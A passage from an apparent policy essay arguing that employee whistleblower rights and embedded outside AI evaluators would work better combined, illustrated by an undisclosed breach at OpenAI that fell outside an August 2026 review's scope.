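An outside evaluator has some advantages over an employee who wants to publish. The developer can't fire the evaluator or cancel her equity, and her organisation can finish the report if she leaves. Readers may also trust a team's systematic review of the evidence more than a memo leaked by one person.

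But employees often know about a problem long before an evaluator does, and a narrow scope can keep the evaluator from hearing about it. When the METR and Redwood investigators were at OpenAI on 15 and 16 August 2026, the company's security team had already recorded the Medicare portal breach, but OpenAI had not yet disclosed it to Australia. The breach had happened a week before the period the investigators were allowed to study. Even if they had heard about it, OpenAI could have redacted it as non-public information.

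Evaluators also need employees to speak frankly. Charnock and colleagues note that interviews can reveal unwritten practices, but staff may censor themselves when evaluators are present. Tomek Korbak's account of his dismissal would make a cautious employee say less to METR, especially as SB 53 probably doesn't protect such conversations.

The two rights would work better together. Staff could have a protected right to take any safety concern to the embedded evaluators, even one outside the scope of the current review, and the evaluators could have the right to investigate and publish. Similarly, federal employees can already take a complaint to an IG, who can turn it into a public audit. The tester with the faulty filter would not have to decide alone what was safe to reveal, and the company could not keep the problem out of a report just by narrowing the review's scope. She would still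 need another route if the evaluators thought her finding too minor or held it back to protect their access.
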